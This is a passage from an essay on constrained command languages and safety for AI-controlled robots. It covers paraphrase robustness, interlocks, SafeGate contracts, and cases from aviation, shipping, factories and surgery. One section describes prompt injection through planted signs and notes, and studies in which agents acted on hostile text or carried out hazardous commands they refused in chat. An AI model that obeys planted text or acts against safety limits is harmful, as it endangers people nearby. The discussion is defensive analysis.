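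Training data probably contributes to the problem. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If every training example of a task uses the same sentence, a model can learn the task without learning which parts of the sentence matter.

People also say things that have nothing to do with the task, such as "right then" before an order. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) added two neutral words to the end of standard instructions. The success rate of one version of SmolVLA, a small model, fell by 76 points. Such additions had little effect on most models. Two random ordinary words changed the success rates of six others by at most 4.5 points on average. The SmolVLA models nearly always switched tasks when the researchers gave them a different instruction, so an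 acceptance test that only checked whether a robot obeyed different orders would have missed the weakness.

### Voting and retraining

Software might reduce this problem by rephrasing the instruction several ways, computing a movement for each version and carrying out the movement closest to the others. Similar voting often helps language models answer questions. Li and colleagues tried it on OpenVLA, an older model that succeeded 85.6% of the time with its training instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Voting among three paraphrases gave 53.2%, which was not clearly better than using one. Adding the training instruction to the vote gave 68.8%, still below the 85.6% from using that instruction alone, because the paraphrases sometimes outvoted it.

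They explain the failure with a simple model. Suppose the right movement is $a^\star$ and wording $k$ produces $a^\star+b_k+\varepsilon_k$, where $b_k$ is a consistent error caused by the wording and $\varepsilon_k$ is random. If the robot averages the movements from $K$ wordings, the expected squared error is

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\rVert^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert^2.$$

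The second term shrinks as $K$ grows. The first term shrinks only if the errors from different wordings cancel out, and most apparently didn't. Li and colleagues picked the most central movement instead of an average, but that movement comes from the same set of wordings. Several paraphrases can produce the same wrong movement, so agreement among them is not a reliable sign of safety.

Retraining worked much better. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for about another hour on its old demonstrations, replacing the ten original instructions with 210 phrasings of the same tasks. They gave a second copy the same amount of extra training using only the original instructions.

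| Version of OpenVLA | Training instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase withheld from training | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Extra training on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Extra training on original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | Not tested |

The second copy shows that the paraphrases made the difference, not the extra hour. A robot that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording, but the last column shows that this one didn't ignore them. The evidence comes from ten tasks, and a language model wrote all the paraphrases. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, but leaving those out made little difference to the estimated drop in performance from rewording.

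This is good evidence that developers can prevent most of the average performance loss from rewording with little effort, but weaker evidence that they can prevent the worst failures. The π0 model that Watts and Cui tested had already trained on rephrased instructions, which had raised its success on natural requests by about 20% in relative terms. It still lost 61 points when they dropped the word "purple". A robot can do well on average across many paraphrases and still fail almost every time on a few of them. Those few matter most for a dangerous machine, and nobody can list them in advance.

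### Rewriting the instruction

Watts and Cui changed the wording of instructions without changing the robot. They measured how well the robot-control model π0 performed with thousands of phrasings, either by running it in simulation or by comparing its predicted gripper movements with human demonstrations. A language model then condensed the results into ten to twenty plain English rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A language model rewrites each new instruction once according to these rules, and the robot acts on the rewritten version.

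This raised π0's success with the survey requests from 23.0% to about 28% on tasks that had not contributed to the rules. Roughly half the gain came from the rules, and the rest from having a language model rephrase the request at all. The robot still did worse than with the benchmark's own instructions.

With π0.5 and a separate set of rules, success on familiar tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. Unfamiliar tasks showed no clear change. Much of the improvement came from changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" in about nine of the 200 test phrases, which raised success on those phrases by 45 points. Their combined gain was about $9\times45=405$ points, compared with 420 points for the 100 familiar-task phrases, which gained 4.2 points on average. A short glossary might have done nearly as well on these tests.

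The rules may also make some instructions work less well, since Watts and Cui got an improvement only by asking for rules that helped on average. When they asked for rules that held across every task, the resulting rulebook changed little and brought no improvement. Rewriting took about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the language model, which is acceptable before a long job but too slow for an order to stop.

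### A phrasebook that nobody wrote

A robot that obeys "stove" but not "hot plate" already has a restricted vocabulary, but nobody chose it or wrote it down, and the operator discovers its limits when the robot fails. A parser for a constrained command language would have rejected "hot plate" before the robot moved. Supporters of constrained commands can reasonably argue that such a robot has the disadvantages of a closed list of commands without the error messages.

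They can't simply copy the wordings a robot responds to best into a manual, however. The IMO chose its phrases so that any trained officer would understand them, whereas "stove" works better than "hot plate" because of how one network happened to learn. The next version may respond better to other words. A written list would protect operators from such changes only if engineers retested every command after each update.

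Supporters of free-form instructions can reply that operators never need to see the list of accepted phrases. Software can translate their words into accepted ones, such as "stove", and retraining can make the choice of word matter less. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a high-level planner handles rephrasings before they reach the part of the model that moves the robot, but the planner then has to understand whatever the operator says.

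The rewritten instruction in Watts and Cui's system is still an ordinary sentence, and no parser checks it. Designers could allow only sentences that engineers have tested, and the rewriter would then translate each request into one of them. This would require accurate matching. Li and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the nearest of only ten training instructions, and the match was wrong for about a quarter of the paraphrases with a changed sentence structure. A robot that received the wrong instruction would competently carry out the wrong task.

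A low success rate also doesn't show how dangerous a robot is. An arm that fails to turn on the stove may have stopped short of the knob or knocked a pan onto the floor, and these benchmarks count both as the same failure. Watts and Cui, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, so their results don't show how much rewording would lower a real robot's success rate.

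### How larger language models handle paraphrases

The models that move robots are small compared with the language models that would do the rewriting, and paraphrasing usually affects larger models much less. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66, though they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

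Typos, missing words and odd spacing lowered scores more. The worst of these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32. Letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate overall but reduced the loss from such errors only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. For a vehicle that takes spoken orders, speech recognition errors may therefore be a bigger problem than unusual phrasing.

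Decisions about physical danger may be fairly stable as well. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four language models on 262 paraphrased scenarios in which they had to choose whether to act first for a living being or an object. Rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. The paraphrases kept every fact and listed the options in the same order, so they were tidier than a frightened operator's instructions would be, and the paper does not claim that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

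Large models do less well at judging what a robot has done. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models recordings of real robots and asked how far each robot had got towards its goal, which they described in about nine equivalent ways. When they changed the sentence structure, GPT-5.1 rated the same recording a success under one description and a failure under another in 20% of cases, compared with 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

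These percentages count a recording if any two of its descriptions led to opposite verdicts, so a single rewording changed the verdict less often, about 7% of the time for GPT-5.1. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. A model with only four billion parameters that researchers trained specifically to judge robots gave opposite verdicts on 7% of the recordings. A yard that wants software to confirm that its vehicle did the job would probably do better with a specialised model than a general one.

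A model that understands an instruction may still fail to make a robot follow it exactly. In *RoboInF*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots instructions about how to do a task, such as which way to carry an object round a divider. GPT-6 Astra, which chose skills for separate software to carry out, completed 28.9% of tasks but only 17.6% as instructed. π0.5, after training on these tasks, completed 79.3% but only 52.4% as instructed.

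One task, shaking a bottle in a specified way, accounts for much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 64.4% of runs but never as instructed. Without that task, the model would average 23.8% for completion and 20.1% for completion as instructed, so in most of its remaining failures it didn't finish the job at all. For π0.5, the gap would still be about 17 percentage points. In the divider task, π0.5 always got the object to its destination but followed the instructions in fewer than half the runs.

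In a freight yard, a robot could bring a trailer to the right bay but take a route full of people. Rewording the order might not help, because the model may understand which route it was told to take and still not follow it. When the way a robot moves matters for safety, designers would do better to make it a setting that conventional software enforces. For example, a speed limiter could enforce a SLOW setting.

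## Whether wording is the main danger

A speed limiter keeps a vehicle slow regardless of how the operator phrases an order or how the software interprets it. This suggests limiting what the machine can do and letting people phrase commands as they like. If a vehicle can't move while someone is standing in front of it, a misunderstood order wastes time but injures nobody. Supporters of this view can also point to commands that are clear but still dangerous.

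### One command, two right answers

The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" leaves little room for misunderstanding. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of sending it to a machine behind a light curtain, a sensor that detects when something interrupts its beams. The machine may run at that speed when the curtain is clear, but if someone has reached through it, the machine has to stay at zero and the software should refuse the same command.

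Taukoor and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the command's text can be right both when the curtain is clear and when it is broken. The text is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Answering at random doesn't help. A rule that allows the command with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ when the curtain is clear and $1-q$ when it is broken. These add up to 1, so on average the rule gets one of the two cases right, whatever $q$ is.

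The proof applies to a parser as much as to a language model. "DELIVER BAY 12 SLOW" is safe if the bay is empty and dangerous if someone is working in it. An operator could add "if the bay is empty", but something would still have to check the bay. Designers could remove the command, but then nobody could use it when it was safe.

The result is close to obvious, but some safety filters for language models read only text. The researchers tried two of them on 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. It had no access to the machine's state in any of these cases.

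### Fifteen pairs

To test models that judge commands, Taukoor and colleagues paired each of 15 commands with two machine states that required opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differed in a single value. For example, opening the inlet valve of a mixing tank was right when the tank was 50% full and wrong at 96%. Four small open language models judged each command on its own, then with the machine's rules, and then with the rules and the current state. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both states.

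| | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional program applying the rules | Not tested | Not tested | 15 |

The three successes without machine state came from random variation, since the models received identical text for both halves of the pair. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, Mistral 24B refused everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. Those scores only reflect the fact that 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe.

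Mistral 7B evidently used the machine-state values in a few cases and ignored them in the rest. It got 4 of 15 pairs right, about as many as random answers would. But random answers would also get about a quarter of the pairs exactly backwards, and no model got any pair backwards with machine state. When the researchers swapped the two states, Mistral 7B again got 4 pairs right.

The conventional program's perfect score shows that the rules and the machine state were enough to decide every case. It doesn't show that the program would keep a real machine safe, because the same rules defined the right answers. The researchers also wrote the commands, chose the values and made up the rules for two of the three machines. The rules for the third, a filling station, came from a working controller. The researchers never sent a command to a machine, and the state they supplied was always complete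 and up to date. A frontier model would probably score much higher in the last column, but it could do better in the first two only by luck.

### What interlocks catch and miss

An interlock resembles the conventional program in the table, except that it is connected to the equipment and keeps checking after the command. The continued checking matters because someone can reach through a light curtain a moment after the software approves an order. Similarly, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second has moved 2 metres since a reading taken one second ago.

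According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), software that filters a robot's commands must finish in time for the controller, use up-to-date estimates of the robot's state, and have a feasible alternative to any command it blocks. That alternative is not always to stop, for example when a vehicle has pinned someone against a wall. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. Depending on the current risk, it lets the robot continue, slows it down, or stops it in one of two ways, always choosing the least restrictive action the risk allows.

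Enforcing a rule works much better than telling a language model about it. *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Raman and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it. Even when experts had worded the rules carefully, the model followed them only 54% of the time in one set of tasks and 62% in another. When separate software checked each action and blocked violations, the model followed the rules every time. On a four-legged robot, the software raised compliance from 34% to 100%, and the robot completed 98% of its tasks with or without it.

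GPT-4 is now old, and newer models probably follow such rules better. The perfect scores also depended on experts checking the software's translation of each rule into temporal logic. Without this check, the simulated robot followed the rules 84% and 94% of the time. Limiting an agent's actions therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem of language, because people usually state the limits in words. But experts can take their time to correct a rule once, while an agent must interpret an operator's command correctly right away.

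An interlock also can't respond to a danger that its sensors don't measure. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) told robots to "put the can on the burner" when the can held compressed air and could explode. Moving the can slowly would not prevent an explosion, and a closed list that included PUT CAN BURNER would accept the command. Seven frontier models refused 73% of the study's harmful requests when people asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On the real robot, the models went along with the burner command in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

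Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, found a similar problem with software whose safety limits covered only the range and speed of a robot arm's movements. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 15 hazardous household instructions, such as "put the knife in the toy basket". It completed 4 and failed at the rest because it was clumsy. Grover then showed the same model the starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. Asking the model first is a promising check, but the test covered only three tasks, the instructions named the dangerous object and its destination, and Grover did not run the check on a moving robot.

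### A safety contract for each command

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which combines a language model's knowledge of hazards with fixed rules. The model receives the command and descriptions of the scene, the robot and the person the robot is serving. It looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that would remain after the task, such as an object someone could trip over. It also lists missing information. If the command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the daughter's age could matter.

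Conventional software then looks up each hazard in a library of human-written templates, which list the conditions that would prevent it. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to the user if critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorises the command.

An authorised command comes with a task safety contract containing three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions halt the robot. In the freight yard, an invariant might keep the vehicle below walking pace whenever a person is within ten metres. A guard might require the trailer's doors to be shut before the vehicle pulls away, and an abort condition might be a person stepping into the vehicle's path.

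Before the robot moves, software works out the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_L$ that its plan should pass through. Every invariant $\varphi$ has to satisfy

$$s_i \models \varphi \quad \text{for all } i,$$

which means that $\varphi$ is true in each state. Each guard has to be true in the state just before its action, and no abort condition may ever be true. A monitor checks the same conditions while the robot works, and after a violation it blocks all further actions, whatever the planner proposes.

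Obi and colleagues tested how systems chose to authorise, defer or reject 230 commands. SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o, judging the commands directly, authorised no unsafe commands but only 43 safe ones. SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the structure around the model.

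No failures in 100 commands is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. In a second test, it blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but a robot that refused everything would have matched that score. The contracts have the least evidence, because the paper reports no figures from its trials on a real robot.

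An ordinary interlock covers fewer hazards than SafeGate, but it doesn't rely on a language model to identify them. If the model fails to list the pressure in the can as a hazard, SafeGate's fixed rules have no hazard to act on, so they authorise the command. A yard could use SafeGate to screen commands and still rely on interlocks to stop the vehicle. Taukoor and colleagues also want independent interlocks in the controller, even where software has already checked the command.

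### Text that is not an order

Constrained commands can block instructions from outsiders that limits on actions may let through. Someone could write an instruction on a sign, label or delivery note that a vehicle might read. An interlock would stop the vehicle from hitting anyone, but not from driving safely to a bay that an outsider had chosen.

This kind of planted instruction is a form of prompt injection, and language models have no built-in boundary to stop it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that developers will ever eliminate this weakness. He prefers conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do to attempts at keeping malicious text away from the model.

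A closed command channel supplies the missing boundary. If the parser takes input only from the operator's console, it never receives words painted on a trailer, even if they form a valid command. This protection comes from the separate channel as much as from the short vocabulary, because a parser that accepted listed phrases from any loudspeaker in the yard would not have it.

The protection disappears if a model elsewhere in the system treats such text as an instruction. For example, if the translation layer also reads delivery notes to find out where each trailer belongs, a hostile note could influence which command it produces. A hostile note could also mislead a planner that decides how to carry out a valid command.

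In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that controlled a robot arm and could also read files and messages. In most of the tests with hostile text, the agents acted on that text even though the user had asked for something harmless. They never refused or asked for confirmation. Some tests involved changes to the robot's configured limits, so designers should keep safety limits where the model can't alter them.

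Ignoring all text in the surroundings would be dangerous too. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". It might direct a vehicle around a roadblock, or someone might have put it there to misdirect it. They propose a defence in which one part of the system interprets the camera images and another decides what to do. The defence preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues, while misleading ones succeeded about 3% of the time.

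A slow vehicle in a yard could follow a simpler rule in which signs can only make it more cautious. They could slow or stop it, but not speed it up or change its destination. An attacker could still use a sign to stop work, and the vehicle would have to wait for its operator at a genuine diversion.

David C also passes on the useful principle that a model reading outside text should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A model that reads notes from haulage companies could suggest a command to the operator but not send one to the vehicle.

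### Who is giving the order

A valid command doesn't show that the speaker is entitled to give it. Anyone near an open microphone could say "DELIVER BAY 12 FAST", and a trespasser could learn the yard's 49 terms from a printed card as easily as a new employee could. People can deceive a machine with fixed phrases, just as they can with natural language, which Freestone worries evolved partly for deception.

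Ten of the test commands that Taukoor and colleagues wrote included a claim of approval. Software can detect such a claim but can't tell from the text whether it is true. With a closed list of commands, an agent can't be misled by the claim, because a command made up of a verb, a place and a speed can't include "the supervisor said it's fine".

The yard needs logins, keys or digital signatures to establish who is speaking, and a record of what each person may order. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, tells operators of industrial equipment that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to systems with AI. Permissions can differ between commands. For example, anyone should be able to stop the vehicle, but only trained operators should be able to order FAST.

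These measures identify a device or an account rather than the person using it, so a key left in a cab works for whoever finds it. They also don't protect against an authorised operator who intends harm. The main defence then is to limit what the vehicle can do, since the speaker is genuine and the command is valid.

### Separating the hazards

Taukoor and colleagues sorted 160 hazardous commands by the information needed to judge them. The last column below shows how their groups apply to a closed list of commands.

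| Hazard | Commands | Effect of a closed list |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 87 | Rejects the command, if the list has no bypass |
| Value outside the permitted range | 35 | Rejects the command, if the list has only permitted values |
| Safety depends on machine state | 28 | None |
| Claims approval without evidence | 10 | Leaves out the claim but doesn't identify the speaker |

A closed list could reject the first two groups, 122 commands or 76% of the total. The researchers decided how many commands of each kind to write, so the 76% doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from wording. A controller that refused excessive speeds and kept its protections switched on would also stop many of these 122, however the operator phrased them.

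The study also can't show that wording matters less than machine state, because every command in it specifies one action and none is ambiguous. Restricted wording helps most when an order has two possible meanings and the machine is allowed to carry out either one, which is where limits on actions help least. Even then, an operator or a translation layer can choose a valid but wrong command.

Researchers would have to vary one thing at a time to find out how much each hazard matters. The 15 pairs keep the command the same and change the machine state. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) earlier tested models on 1,960 pairs of requests and images. In half of the pairs, the image showed a situation that made the request unsafe.

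*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction. For instance, lighting a candle on a coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on a windowsill beside curtains is not. On 1,512 such pairs, 13 models from 2025 and earlier judged both instructions correctly only 24.1% of the time on average. Random guessing would score about the same, but the models mostly failed by approving both instructions. Training raised two small models to 90.8% on pairs they had not seen, so developers can improve this kind of judgement, at least for scenes like those in the training data.

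Neither kind of pair measures misunderstanding. Researchers could measure it by keeping the scene and the operator's goal the same while varying the wording, and by including some orders with two permitted meanings. In a further set of tests, they could keep the command the same and change who sent it, or put the same words on a sign.

They could run all these tests on a simulated yard vehicle with and without a closed list, and with and without interlocks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 tasks led to these numbers of collisions:

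| | Free-form instructions | Closed list |
|---|---|---|
| No interlocks | 40 | 25 |
| Interlocks | 6 | 4 |

The closed list would prevent 15 collisions in a vehicle without interlocks but only 2 in a vehicle with them. On these numbers, a yard should install the interlocks first and then decide whether preventing the last 2 collisions justifies the training and delays. The researchers should count trips to the wrong bay separately, because interlocks would hardly reduce them. For an armed drone, the equivalent mistake is attacking the wrong target, which an interlock can't prevent if both targets are within the area where the drone may fire.

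## Which machines could adopt a constrained command language

Airlines, ports and hospitals have to weigh the benefits of a closed list against its costs just as the freight yard does, but with very different machines. The evidence so far suggests five tests of whether a machine suits a constrained command language:

1. A small, trained group of operators commands it. Fixed phrases help people who have practised them and hinder people who haven't.
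2. It has a limited set of actions, so that a list can cover them and engineers can test them.
3. Its operators already share a standard language. Otherwise someone has to invent one and persuade rival manufacturers to adopt it.
4. It can do something safe after rejecting a command. A trailer can wait where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.
5. Operators have time to confirm a command before it takes effect.

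### Aircraft

Air traffic controllers already send airliners commands from a closed list. With controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), a controller picks a message, fills in the blanks and sends it as text to a single aircraft. *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions for controllers, lists nine messages about crossing a point, such as "CROSS (position) AT (altitude)". Pilots answer an instruction with WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY, and a yes-or-no question with AFFIRM, NEGATIVE or STANDBY.

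CPDLC also has a free-text field for information that fits none of the formats, as SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* explains. The FAA forbids controllers to put control instructions in it. Under the plan for the first service between US airports, the ground system would reject any pilot message that contained free text, and the controller would never see it (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2017, *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*). A pilot who added "passenger unwell" to a standard request for a lower altitude would have to repeat the request by radio.

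A closed set of messages is not necessarily a small one. "CROSS (position) AT AND MAINTAIN (altitude) AT (speed)" is a single entry on the list, but with 1,000 positions, 40 altitudes and 30 speeds it has

$$1{,}000 \times 40 \times 30 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

versions. Testing them all at one minute each would take more than two years. Software can check the form of every such message, but engineers can only sample what an aircraft does with them.

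Data link prevents mishearing and mix-ups between call signs, and it lets a pilot reread an instruction. Pilots still have to understand the English on the screen, so a 2019 paper for a regional meeting of ICAO overstated the benefits when it listed removal of the language barrier among them.

Pilots also misread data-link messages. In *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, Cardosi and Lennertz (2022) analysed more than 4,000 official reports of pilots' deviations over oceans and between airports. Some pilots had read what they expected to see, or flown to an altitude they had requested but not received. Others had treated a controller's question as permission. The most common data-link error involved conditional clearances, which pilots in IATA's survey had also complained about. The reports leave out messages that pilots followed correctly, so they don't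 show whether data link is safer than voice overall.

Software would avoid many of these mistakes. Hopes for a particular altitude wouldn't affect how it interprets a message, and it can distinguish a question from an instruction by the message's code number. CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains* reports that crews have complained of messages arriving faster than they can process them while flying. A computer could queue them. Data-link messages may therefore suit autonomous aircraft better than the human pilots who use them now.

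The list has had gaps, however. FANS 1/A, a common data-link system, gives pilots no way to answer UNABLE to a message that expects ROGER. Controllers also have to acknowledge emergency messages from these aircraft by some other means. Designers of a command language need to list the replies as carefully as the commands. One message on the aviation list fills a serious gap in ordinary speech: "(remaining fuel) OF FUEL REMAINING AND (remaining souls) SOULS ON BOARD". The Avianca crew could not have sent it without stating how much fuel they had left.

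An aircraft that rejects a message can usually keep to its last clearance. This is safe for a while in cruise, but much less safe when the aircraft is descending towards a mountain or another aircraft and there is less time to act. The FAA tells controllers to minimise data link during critical phases of flight, and to give urgent clearances by voice if they can. An autonomous airliner that understood only data-link messages would therefore be hardest to direct during those phases and when a clearance was urgent.

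Current autonomous aircraft mostly don't have to understand air traffic controllers. Reliable Robotics, a US company, flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, but a remote pilot supervised the flight from the ground. Garmin's Autoland, which can land some light aircraft when the pilot is unable to, broadcasts its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice, and controllers move other traffic out of its way. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin had lost pressure. Controllers can clear the way because such landings are rare. Aircraft that flew themselves every day would have to understand and obey controllers, whose speech near airports often departs from the standard wording.

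### Ships

Ships' officers are few and trained, and they have had a common set of phrases for decades. The International Maritime Organization adopted a navigational vocabulary in 1977 and later replaced it with the more comprehensive Standard Marine Communication Phrases. Helm and engine orders form a short list, and the officer usually has time to hear the helmsman repeat an order.

However, officers use these phrases unevenly. Zheliaskov, Soroka and colleagues brought together earlier surveys and recordings in *Developing Professional Linguistic Competence in Multilingual Ship Crews*. About 65% of seafarers considered the phrases necessary for talking to other ships and to shore. For talk on board, 48% called them mandatory, 41% recommended and nearly 10% optional. The confusion is understandable, because the certification rule requires officers to be able to use the phrases, but not to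 use them on every call.

Recordings of routine radio traffic show which parts of the standard have survived:

| Part of the standard | How often speakers used it |
|---|---|
| Phonetic alphabet | 100% |
| Repetition and confirmation of the message | 58.9% |
| "Over" at the end of a turn | 8.9% |
| Message markers, such as INSTRUCTION or ADVICE | 5.8% |

Zheliaskov and colleagues think that busy officers drop the parts that take the most mental effort. The percentages don't separate busy moments from quiet ones, so officers may instead leave out what they find unnecessary. Either way, a machine that accepted only messages with a marker would have rejected about 94% of this traffic. The markers are also what a machine would need most, since they distinguish an order from a suggestion.

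Training may partly explain this. *Practical Communication Approach in Maritime English* reports a survey in which 35.8% of respondents said they used the phrases to learn Maritime English, half as many as named internet and media courses. It would be risky to assume that seafarers know the whole list because it is official.

Developers who want software to understand ships' radio also have few real recordings to work with. *Generating Realistic, Protocol-Compliant Maritime Radio Dialogues using Self-Instruct and Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) presents a way to generate artificial dialogues and check each one with 26 filters, including for compliance with IMO's phrases. Software trained only on such dialogues might do badly with real officers, who leave out most of the markers. The dialogues would be more useful for training software to produce radio messages than to understand them.

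In May 2026 IMO adopted international rules for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code has been in effect since 1 July but is voluntary. IMO expects a mandatory version to take effect on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

The Code extends the existing rules on working language to remote operators, so an operator ashore will generally speak English to other ships and to traffic services, as an officer on the bridge would. The chapters on navigation and remote operation prescribe no vocabulary for commanding the ship itself, but they provide for something similar to a constrained command with confirmation. The navigation system works from a machine-readable voyage plan. It can't use or change the plan until the master has verified and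 approved it, and it has to confirm to the master that it received the plan correctly.

Under the Code, a ship that leaves the conditions it can handle should also enter a predefined "fallback state" that avoids harm to people and other ships. The ship could use the same states when a command is rejected, for example by slowing down in open water. In a narrow channel with a strong current, there may be no fallback state that stays safe for long, so the operator needs the override, which the Code says should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

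Ships' officers, like pilots, learn what others nearby will do by overhearing them on the radio, and they would lose this if private data messages replaced voice. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), guidance for the shore stations that manage ship traffic, recommends that stations and ships be able to use both voice and digital messages, with the same meaning in each. A station might speak an instruction while also sending it digitally. Fixed phrases make this much easier, because software can store the spoken and digital versions of each message as a pair.

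### Industrial machines

Most factory machines already have a closed list of commands, given through buttons, switches and menus. The operators are usually employees the factory can train, and the machine has a few dozen functions at most. Stopping is safe in most cases, with exceptions such as a furnace full of molten metal or a crane with a load in the air.

US construction rules already set a format for spoken commands to crane operators. Each voice signal must give the function and direction, then the distance or speed, and finally the function and "stop". The crew must agree on the signals before work begins, and the operator must obey a stop signal from anyone. A parser could enforce this format with little change to what crews already say. Few other machines have an equivalent standard, but a factory can write its own list of commands for its machines without waiting for an international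 agreement.

Taukoor and colleagues describe a language-model interface that Hofmann and colleagues built for a spray-coating machine. The model changes values on the machine through OPC UA, an industrial communication protocol, with no safety check between the model and the controller. The builders noted that a check could be added, and this would not be hard because the machine already exposes a finite set of named variables. Engineers would have to list the variables the model may change and the limits for each, then have a parser reject everything else. A permitted value can still be dangerous in the wrong machine state, so the interlocks would have to stay.

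There is little evidence that language models translate factory commands well. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* proposes its system for industry, but its example commands concern laptops, books and couches. A factory considering a language model for a machine with twenty functions should compare it with twenty labelled buttons. The model may help a technician adjust a value deep in a menu, or a worker whose hands are full, but it is harder to justify for starting a press.

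### Surgical robots

In the 1990s, surgeons used a constrained command language to move a camera inside their patients. In keyhole surgery, an assistant normally holds the camera while the surgeon works with both hands. The US company Computer Motion replaced the assistant with a robot arm called AESOP. Later versions responded to short spoken commands such as "AESOP, move left". Surgeons recorded their voices beforehand so the software could recognise them.

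A surgical camera holder is an almost ideal candidate for a constrained command language. One trained person commands it, it moves in only a few directions, and it can safely keep still if it doesn't recognise a command. Surgeons have little need to confirm commands, because they can see at once if the picture moves the wrong way and correct it. The lack of a standard language mattered little because the commands were only a dozen plain words.

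Voice control nevertheless did not become the usual way to operate surgical robots. Intuitive Surgical merged with Computer Motion in 2003, and surgeons move the camera on its da Vinci robot with hand controls and a pedal. Words are a clumsy way to specify a continuous movement, since the surgeon has to say "left" and then judge when to say "stop". The alternatives to a constrained language therefore include joysticks and pedals as well as unrestricted speech.

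Some recent research robots take commands in ordinary English. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University demonstrated SRT-H, which carried out a main part of gallbladder removal on organs from pigs. One model monitors the operation and issues instructions in English, and a second turns them into movements. People can also speak to the robot, with requests such as "grab the gallbladder head" or "move the left arm a bit to the left". A parser for a constrained language would reject "a bit", but it may be the most natural thing for a surgeon to say when correcting a grip by a few millimetres.

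The surgical robot SRT-H succeeded with all eight gallbladders, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%, and the organs were dead, so they couldn't bleed. A short list of commands could cover the steps of the operation, such as placing a clip or cutting a duct, but not the corrections between them. A sensible division would let the surgeon correct small movements in ordinary language but require an exact command, with the duct highlighted on the screen, before the robot cuts. Waiting for that command is normally safe, but not when the patient is already bleeding, so the surgeon needs to be able to take over by hand.

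### Military vehicles

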